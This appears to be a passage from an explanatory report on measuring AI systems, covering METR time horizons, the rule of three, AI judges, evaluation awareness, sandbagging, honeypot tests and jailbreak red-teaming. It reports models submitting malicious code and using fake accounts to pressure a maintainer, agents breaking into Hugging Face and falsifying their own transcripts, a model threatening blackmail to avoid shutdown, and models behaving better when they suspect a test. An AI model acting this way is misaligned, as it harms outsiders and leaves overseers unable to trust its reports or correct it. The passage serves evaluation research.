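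Repeated runs of the same task often give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied METR's software tests, in which models typically attempt each task several times. A model succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Tasks can also resemble each other, and METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families.

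Error bars cover only the variation that testers have allowed for. They don't widen when the answer key is wrong or when the questions differ from those that users ask. Apollo Research pointed out that relabelling the options in a multiple-choice test can change accuracy by about five points, and error bars calculated from one version of the test wouldn't include that variation.

### When a test finds no failures

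When a model passes every trial, the standard error formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the testers had proved that the model never fails. A better approach is to calculate the highest failure rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of the model passing every trial.

If a system fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system used 10 million times would fail about 10,000 times.

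| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower or zero. But a developer that wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If testers see one failure in 3,000 trials, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

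The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that testers notice every failure. All three assumptions tend to fail in deployment. Testers might produce 3,000 trials by rewording 30 scenarios a hundred times each. If the model reacts the same way to every rewording of a scenario, they have only 30 independent trials, and a failure rate of about 10% is still possible. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for 3,000 independent trials doubles to 0.2%.

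Real use also includes situations that the test left out. Suppose a model fails in 10% of conversations in a language that the testers didn't try, and that language accounts for 2% of use. The model would fail 20,000 times in 10 million conversations, and no number of trials in English would reveal the problem. Attackers can raise the failure rate further by searching for inputs that cause failures and reusing them. Developers also update models and connect them to new tools, so the system in use may no longer be the one they tested. Some researchers use red-team data to forecast failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests, but those methods also depend on assumptions.

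### Why a test gives a lower bound

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, provided the model didn't succeed by luck, by remembering leaked answers or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model that fails a task might still succeed with clearer instructions, better tools, more time or further training. For a dangerous ability, an upper bound would be more useful, since a developer wants to know the most that a determined user could get out of the model.

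METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff try to get close to a model's best performance. They first use a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps) and to fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger test set, so that the scaffold isn't tuned to the tasks that produce the final score. Afterwards they check whether the model reached its token limit and whether it cheated.

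This procedure shows that testers made an effort, but not how much a greater effort would have achieved. A controlled elicitation experiment can estimate that. Testers keep the model, tasks and scoring rule the same and change only one part of the elicitation, such as the tools, the time limit or the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with basic tools, 35% with better tools, and 50% when it can also write ten times as much text. A report based on the basic setup would have understated the model's ability by 30 percentage points. If another tenfold increase in text raised the score only to 51%, the testers would have some reason to think that even longer runs would add little. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, they should report it as a minimum.

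Testers should measure the effect of repeated attempts in a separate experiment. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time, which matters if an attacker can tell which attempt worked. The gain is smaller when a model makes the same mistake every time, so it can't be calculated from a single run.

Even a thorough experiment can't rule out that an untried technique would get better results from the model. Developers could estimate how much they usually miss by comparing their results at release with the best results outsiders get from the same model six months later. A model that underperforms on purpose would undermine these comparisons, because its low scores might have nothing to do with the test setup.

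### Calibrating an AI judge

Many tests have no answer key that a simple program can apply, so researchers use another language model to grade the answers. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used an AI judge for at least some of the scoring. Testers need to know what errors such a judge makes before they can interpret its scores.

A test result can be consistent and still be untrustworthy. Truong and Koyejo, in *AI Measurement Science*, give the example of position bias, in which a judge favours an answer because of where it appears in a list. A judge that always prefers the first answer will give the same verdict every time, so a reliability check would not reveal the bias. Testers can expose it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders.

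Evaluators can find other errors by comparing an AI judge with experts on a sample the judge wasn't tuned on. They should record misses and false alarms separately, because the two have different consequences. Bean and colleagues checked their AI screener against 50 papers that people had labelled, and it got an F1 score of 84%, which combines the share of selected papers that were relevant and the share of relevant papers that the screener found. Experts later removed the papers it had wrongly let through, but nobody recovered the relevant ones it had discarded, so only those misses could affect the final results.

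Once testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its results:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 8% of a model's answers as harmful. If its false alarm rate is 5% and its miss rate is 30%, about 4.6% of the answers are actually harmful. If the false alarm rate is 7% instead, only 1.6% are. Experts would have to label many answers to tell these cases apart. Even with 500 answers that experts labeled harmless, a measured false alarm rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. When failures are rare, most of the answers a judge flags may be false alarms, and having people check every flagged answer and a sample of the rest can take less work than measuring the judge's error rates precisely.

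A calibration also goes out of date. A new model may write more persuasively or fail in ways the sample didn't include, so the judge's old error rates may not apply to it. Testers should repeat the comparison for each new model and each kind of task.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon, the measure behind several of the forecasts discussed earlier, shows how these requirements interact. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Models usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do, so the time horizon is not how long a model can work alone, though people often mistake it for that.

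METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a curve that relates success to task length:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

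Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero.

For example, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 77% on one-hour tasks and 35% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 80%, is only about 48 minutes. Success rates can also vary widely between tasks close to the 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks close to that length and always failed on another third.

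### Why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide

To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. METR (2026) reported that a January update had raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that were eight hours or longer, but only to 31. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

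This is why the confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate mentioned earlier was so wide, especially above the estimate, running from 5.3 to 66 hours. The easier tasks showed fairly clearly that the model could handle several hours of work, but there were too few hard tasks to show where its ability ended. METR's David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If a safety rule had applied above a horizon of 24 hours, the test could not have shown whether the model exceeded that limit.

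With so few hard tasks, choices in the analysis also matter more. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. By May METR had added a warning to its charts that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a new set of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's earlier chart had shown time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that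 would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, which should worry anyone who uses similar models to judge open-ended work.

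Most of METR's original tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, and developers can train models directly on problems of that kind. So a steep trend on these tasks doesn't show that the trend is equally steep for work where success is hard to define. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

### What two reanalyses found

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes a human doubles. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they replaced the straight line this assumption implies with a flexible curve. The curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, but close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,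 although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results better than the straight line on tasks not used to fit it.

The correction mainly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and it moves some of their estimates outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time, the results almost matched METR's horizons after rescaling. So METR's chart seems to track ability well, but the hours and minutes on its axis are harder to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that tasks longer than those in the suite might have another flat or steep stretch, which nobody could detect from the existing data.

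In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times, which METR treats as exact even when they rest on a few attempts or an expert's guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 could become anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

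In every version of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which is about 12 days for a four-month doubling time. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error that varies with task length wouldn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

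A stable trend in past data also doesn't determine future results. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable statistical models fit METR's results about equally well but produce very different forecasts.

Neither reanalysis examined whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons at 80% reliability with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, which adds uncertainty to both ratios. Some internal requests may also be impossible to complete. If 15% were, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon could be very short even if it were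 good at feasible work. Giving human staff a random sample of the same requests would show how much of the gap is due to impossible ones.

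## What if a system acts differently when it is tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that has it may behave better or worse in the test than it would in real use. This undermines conclusions about real use drawn from test results, because those conclusions assume the model behaves the same way in both.

Extra trials of the same kind don't fix this. Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see it misbehave in about 0.05% of trials. After 30,000 trials they would expect about 15 failures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03% to 0.08%. The rate in real use is more than ten times the top of that interval. Another 30,000 trials would narrow the interval around the same wrong figure. If the model recognised every test, testers would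 never see a failure.

Success on a capability test is valid evidence even if the model can detect that it is being tested, because a model that writes a working program is able to write it. Good behaviour on an alignment test, which checks whether a model will misbehave, is harder to interpret. If the model behaves well because the situation looks like a test, the result shows only that it can identify the behaviour testers want.

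### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and even when it does mention one, its behaviour may stay the same. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both models could tell test scenarios from real use. Anyone who counted only unprompted remarks might have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse at recognising tests.

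Test results also depend on what a model thinks the test is for. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two beliefs that bias results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are a simulation may do things it would avoid in the real world, so the test overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model thinks testers are checking its conduct, since it may then behave better than it otherwise would.

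To show that a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested, researchers have to change that belief while keeping the task the same. Comparing runs where the model voiced suspicion with runs where it didn't gives weaker evidence, because an obvious temptation to misbehave might make the model suspicious and, separately, make it more likely to refuse.

### How researchers measure test awareness

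The simplest method is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. This is easy to do, but it misses suspicions that never appear in the writing. The count also depends on what researchers treat as a mention, since the idea may come up briefly and then be dropped.

Researchers can also ask the model what the task was for, or have it sort transcripts into tests and real use. The transcripts need to include both kinds, because a model that labels everything a test would identify every test correctly. Asking directly can suggest to the model that it was being tested, so its answer shows whether it could recognise the test, not whether it did so during the task.

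A third method is to examine the model's internal computations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

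| Measure | System | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning raises an alignment test | Mythos 5 | 2% |
| Model identifies an alignment test when asked | Mythos 5 | 45% |
| Written reasoning states that tool results are fake | GPT-6 Astra | 89% |
| Internal readings link test awareness to a choice | Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Model shows simulation awareness during real work | OpenAI's internal use | 0.76% |

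Järviniemi and colleagues got the figures for Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra from simulated hacking challenges they ran, and they cite the last figure from OpenAI. At that rate, about 7,600 of every million real tasks would look like tests to the model, so a model's suspicion is weak evidence that it is being tested.

None of these percentages measures how much awareness changed the results, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of that. Suppose 2% of audit transcripts contain misconduct, and awareness shaped a choice in 43%. Without awareness, the misconduct rate could be as low as zero, if the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real, or as high as 45%, if awareness prevented misconduct in all of the 43%.

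Researchers could narrow this range by weakening the internal pattern that accompanies test awareness and running the same scenarios again. If misconduct rose from 2% to 8%, awareness had probably been reducing it. They would also need to weaken unrelated patterns by the same amount, because any interference with a model's internals might make it behave worse.

### The Mythos 5 replay

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of several models with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*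 (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so one obvious explanation was that it thought they were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested that explanation. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during its long task, from the point where it was about to submit the code, and let the model continue from there in a simulation with no internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

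After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would. But even with all 16, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, so the information about the victim made no visible difference to its behavior. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate under this prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

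A test that relied on questions would have missed this, since the model gave the right answers. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, still showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

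The replay also started late, after the model had settled on its plan. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), recognising harm early reduced attacks, but models almost never stopped once they had begun. The same 16 facts might have had more effect earlier in the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But these later Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did.

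UK AISI therefore says that it can't confidently credit the drop to better alignment. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed. A model could have learned both to respect limits and to spot this kind of test, and the data can't show how much each contributed to the drop. Excluding the runs where a newer model voiced suspicion wouldn't solve this problem, because the model may have had the same suspicion in other runs without writing it down.

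There are other reasons to interpret the zeros cautiously. Opus 5.5 completed 300 runs, and if these were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about 1%. But they were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and if the model always did the same thing in a given scenario, the limit would be about 3%. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but when it gave up, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. A more capable version with the same tendencies might have carried out the attack.

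### Agents that investigated their own scoring

A second case, from July 2026, suggests that models are not necessarily safer when they know they are in a test, although the Mythos 5 case might suggest they are. During another cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had managed to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack.

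Many of these agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify solutions they had reached in the wrong way, so some looked for ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

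These agents behaved worse because they knew that someone would score their work. They were trying to score well on hacking skill, which gave them no reason to look well behaved. A model's awareness of a test is therefore no safeguard unless the model also thinks that testers will judge its conduct. The falsified records are also a problem because researchers rely on the same kind of transcript to find out what a model suspected.

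METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a contractor from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied mainly those that used the message board, so the findings don't show how common this interest in scoring was among the other agents.

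### Deliberate underperformance

METR's agents tried to raise their scores. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging, for example if a high score on a dangerous skill would lead its developer to restrict it. Sandbagging matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks some ability, since the only evidence for that argument is the model's failures on tests.

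A model can get a low score without sandbagging. It may lack the skill, the testers may have given it poor tools, or it may have refused some questions. To show that it is sandbagging, researchers would have to show that it can do the task elsewhere and that something about the test lowers its score. They might give it the same chemistry questions twice, changing only the sentence that says what will happen if it does well. If it answers 60% correctly when nothing depends on the result and 30% when a high score would delay its release, lack of skill can't explain the difference.

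Researchers can't study sandbagging that nobody has noticed, so they have to create it in controlled studies. They train some models to hide a skill in response to a secret cue, then mix them with honest models that lack the skill. Auditors who don't know the cue try to tell them apart. The auditors' detection rate means little without their false alarm rate. Suppose five of every 100 models sandbag, and the auditors catch 80% of those but also flag 40% of the honest models. They would flag 42 models, of which only four would be sandbagging.

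According to Mahran's theory, a capable model can in principle answer exactly as a weaker one would, which is a problem for auditors who look only at answers. Further training may reveal more. If training on a few worked examples raises an honest model's score from 30% to 35% and a suspect model's from 30% to 70%, the suspect model probably had the skill already. The comparison is less reliable if the two models learn at different speeds. A model that learned to sandbag by itself also might not respond to the training in the same way as one that researchers trained to sandbag.

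### The dispute over staged temptations

Many tests of a model's tendencies put it in an invented situation where misconduct would benefit the model. Researchers call this a honeypot. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the best-known example, in which Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that the user planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair.

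The researchers adjusted the scenario many times. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, explained that if a model emailed the chief executive instead of resorting to blackmail, they added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. They kept closing off options until blackmail was the model's best way to avoid the shutdown. To critics, this looks like steering the model toward a result that would make headlines. Lynch replied that the model could always have recognised the harm and accepted its replacement.

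In a July report, UK AISI researchers criticised such studies more broadly, finding that many relied on anecdotes, had no hypotheses or control conditions, and drew exaggerated conclusions. They compared this work to 1970s studies in which scientists, excited by the prospect of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' signing. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, said that finding one prompt that produces the behaviour isn't enough, and that safety research should establish how likely the behaviour is, what makes it likelier and why it happens. Harry Mayne at Oxford added that scheming requires intent, so the model would have to act of its own accord.

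Defenders reply that they are looking for dangers worth knowing about, and that it is better to find them in fictional scenarios than in real use. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, said its discussion had made very clear that this was a stress test and not normal use. Others objected that the criticism didn't apply to every study. UK AISI's researchers agreed, and praised the strong control condition in an earlier experiment led by Ryan Greenblatt. Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the blackmail study, wanted more training in experimental design but thought the field would still need faster, less rigorous exploration.

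Much of this dispute comes from using the same kind of study to establish both whether a behaviour exists and how common it is. A staged temptation can show only the first, because the researchers chose the scenario for producing the behaviour. If they tried 200 scenarios and a model blackmailed someone in 90% of runs of one of them, the 90% applies only to that scenario. Good behaviour in an obviously staged scenario is also weak reassurance, since the model may have recognised that it was staged.

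Critics can't as easily dismiss bad behaviour by saying the model knew the scene was fake. In UK AISI's incident, Mythos 5 made a similar claim about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because the excuse is reassuring only if the model can reliably tell when a situation is real. But whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence was one of the main points of disagreement among the experts UK AISI interviewed.

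### Realistic tests and evidence from real use

Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise, but clues are difficult to remove. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

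Realistic tests can also be dangerous. UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, which made the test realistic but also let Mythos 5 reach outsiders. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." According to Anthropic, internet access is no longer standard in UK AISI's cyber tests. A test without it has to simulate whatever the model looks for online, and every implausible reply is another clue that the model is being tested. GPT-6 Astra detected tests so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay results.

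Testers can start a scenario from records of real work, much as the Mythos 5 replay started from the record of an earlier test, so that at least the opening is authentic. Such tests cover only situations that have already come up, and everything after the opening is still simulated. Developers can also train a model to act the same way whether or not it suspects a test, which Anthropic asks of Claude in its constitution. But to find out whether the training worked, they need to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

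Monitoring a system in real use can reveal behaviour that tests miss. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology discusses an earlier model that Anthropic put through a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use by staff. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on releasing a model in stages and watching what it does.

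The drawback is that any harm has already happened by the time someone notices it. A small first stage also reveals little about rare failures, since 10,000 tasks would have only a 1% chance of including a failure that happens once in a million tasks. The monitor then has to catch any failure that occurs, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A model that suspects it is being monitored may also behave as it would in a test.

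Tests and staged release are more useful together, because the developer can use each early stage to check the prediction made before it. Suppose replays of real work suggest that a model will exceed its permissions once in 10,000 tasks. The developer should then expect about two cases in 20,000 monitored tasks with limited access. If it finds 12, the test probably understated the rate by a factor of about six, and the developer has reason to distrust the test's other reassuring results. If it finds two, the result supports the test's prediction, but only for the kinds of task in that stage and the kinds of misconduct the monitor can detect.

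## What can red-teaming show?

Red-teamers look for failures before they happen and go straight to the cases most likely to go wrong, whereas staged release reveals failures only afterward.

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, provided someone else can reproduce it. Failing to find a weakness is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the testers may have lacked the necessary time, skill or access. The rule of three can't be used to bound the failure rate in real use, since red-teamers choose their attempts instead of drawing them at random from that use, and the next attacker will choose different ones.

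Much of the published work looks for jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four outside organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met the company's severity criteria. But OpenAI's own searches found new ones that got the model to help develop software exploits. Its staff could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, while the outside testers saw only which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the jailbreaks OpenAI found may not have met the same criteria, but the outside result alone would have been falsely reassuring.

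### From threat model to retest

Red-teaming starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. For biological weapons, OpenAI considers both a novice who wants to make a known pathogen and an expert who wants to make a new one. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries more about an attack method that keeps working than about a single bad answer.

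After the search, someone has to decide what counts as a successful jailbreak. An AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed standard. OpenAI first assesses how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks, then how much skill the model loses when someone uses the jailbreak. The loss matters because a jailbroken model that gives useless answers is less dangerous than one that works as well as before. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it is working with industry partners on a common rating system.

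Developers then fix the weakness and test again. For Astra, OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched for new methods. The old cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, and only the search for new methods found further jailbreaks. A retest that only replays known attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that a new search would find.

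Replaying old attacks also makes a new model look better than its predecessor. On one fixed set of prompts about severe biological risks, Astra refused 98.2% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. The comparison is unfair because OpenAI had generated those prompts to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which makes Astra's own score more convincing.

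### Experts, contests and automated searchers

Human experts can study a system and invent a method nobody has tried, but they are few and their time is expensive. Public contests bring in many more people with different ideas, and testers can reuse the entrants' attacks. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, tested Astra on 1,810 of these attacks, which use hidden instructions to try to redirect an AI agent. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, contest entrants choose where to focus their effort, and organisers may not know how long the unsuccessful ones tried.

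Automated search programs can run the same attacks on every model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and used a program to recombine them. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

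| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert guidance multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. UK AISI's experts had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours, according to a summary by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks before release, so FAR.AI faced a harder target. But UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar methods, so $14,000 may be a poor estimate of what a skilled attacker would need to spend.

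Experts can also work with automated search tools. Anthropic reports that government testers built a system that refined a weaker jailbreak step by step until it became universal. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Turning effort into a measurement

If nearly every system can be broken, red-teaming is more useful for measuring how much work that takes. When UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, its team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one in the later system took more than seven hours and a new method. UK AISI expects a novice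 would need far longer.

The fortyfold rise comes from two tests in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it isn't a general trend in AI safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's safeguards lead, breaking the safeguards took about 10 minutes for less protected requests. The time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours across different providers' latest models. Safeguards on models whose weights anyone can download also failed quickly, because users can easily remove the models' trained refusals and switch off separate monitors. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

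A single recorded time also depends on luck and on who did the work. Developers would learn more by giving several testers the same task and recording how many have succeeded after each hour. Suppose ten testers get 20 hours each, and two succeed within five hours, five within ten and six within 20. The four who failed should be counted as needing more than 20 hours, because leaving them out would make the safeguard look weaker than it is. If attackers share what they find, the quickest ones matter most. With the 20% success rate at five hours in this example, ten independent attackers would have an 89% chance that at least one succeeds within five hours.

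The number of attempts matters for the same reason. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra passes at a given number of attempts only if it withstands all of them. In an internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks. If each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. Real attacks are often related, so here too testers have to measure the effect of more attempts directly.

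Reports also need to record what access testers had. For one collaboration, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased safeguard prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. It also let testers switch off individual defences. An attack that takes five hours to find with this access might take an outsider much longer. If testers with this access find nothing, that is also better evidence that the safeguards work than the same result from people with ordinary accounts.

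Computing time also doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 or Astra faced the more thorough search for jailbreaks. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for GPT-5.6, measured in hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It reports about 200,000 for Astra, but that figure covers only one part of the work and leaves out the attacking models' own computation. OpenAI's attacking programs had also become more efficient.

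### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer also needs to know whether a rare failure will occur among billions of ordinary requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this from small samples in which the failure may never have appeared. Because a model's answers vary, it might refuse a request once but comply on the five-hundredth try. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it will show the bad behaviour.

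A larger set of queries will usually include a riskier worst one, and Jones and colleagues found that this risk grows in a regular way. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, then for large n:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from a line fitted to the ten highest scores in the sample. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula implies that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

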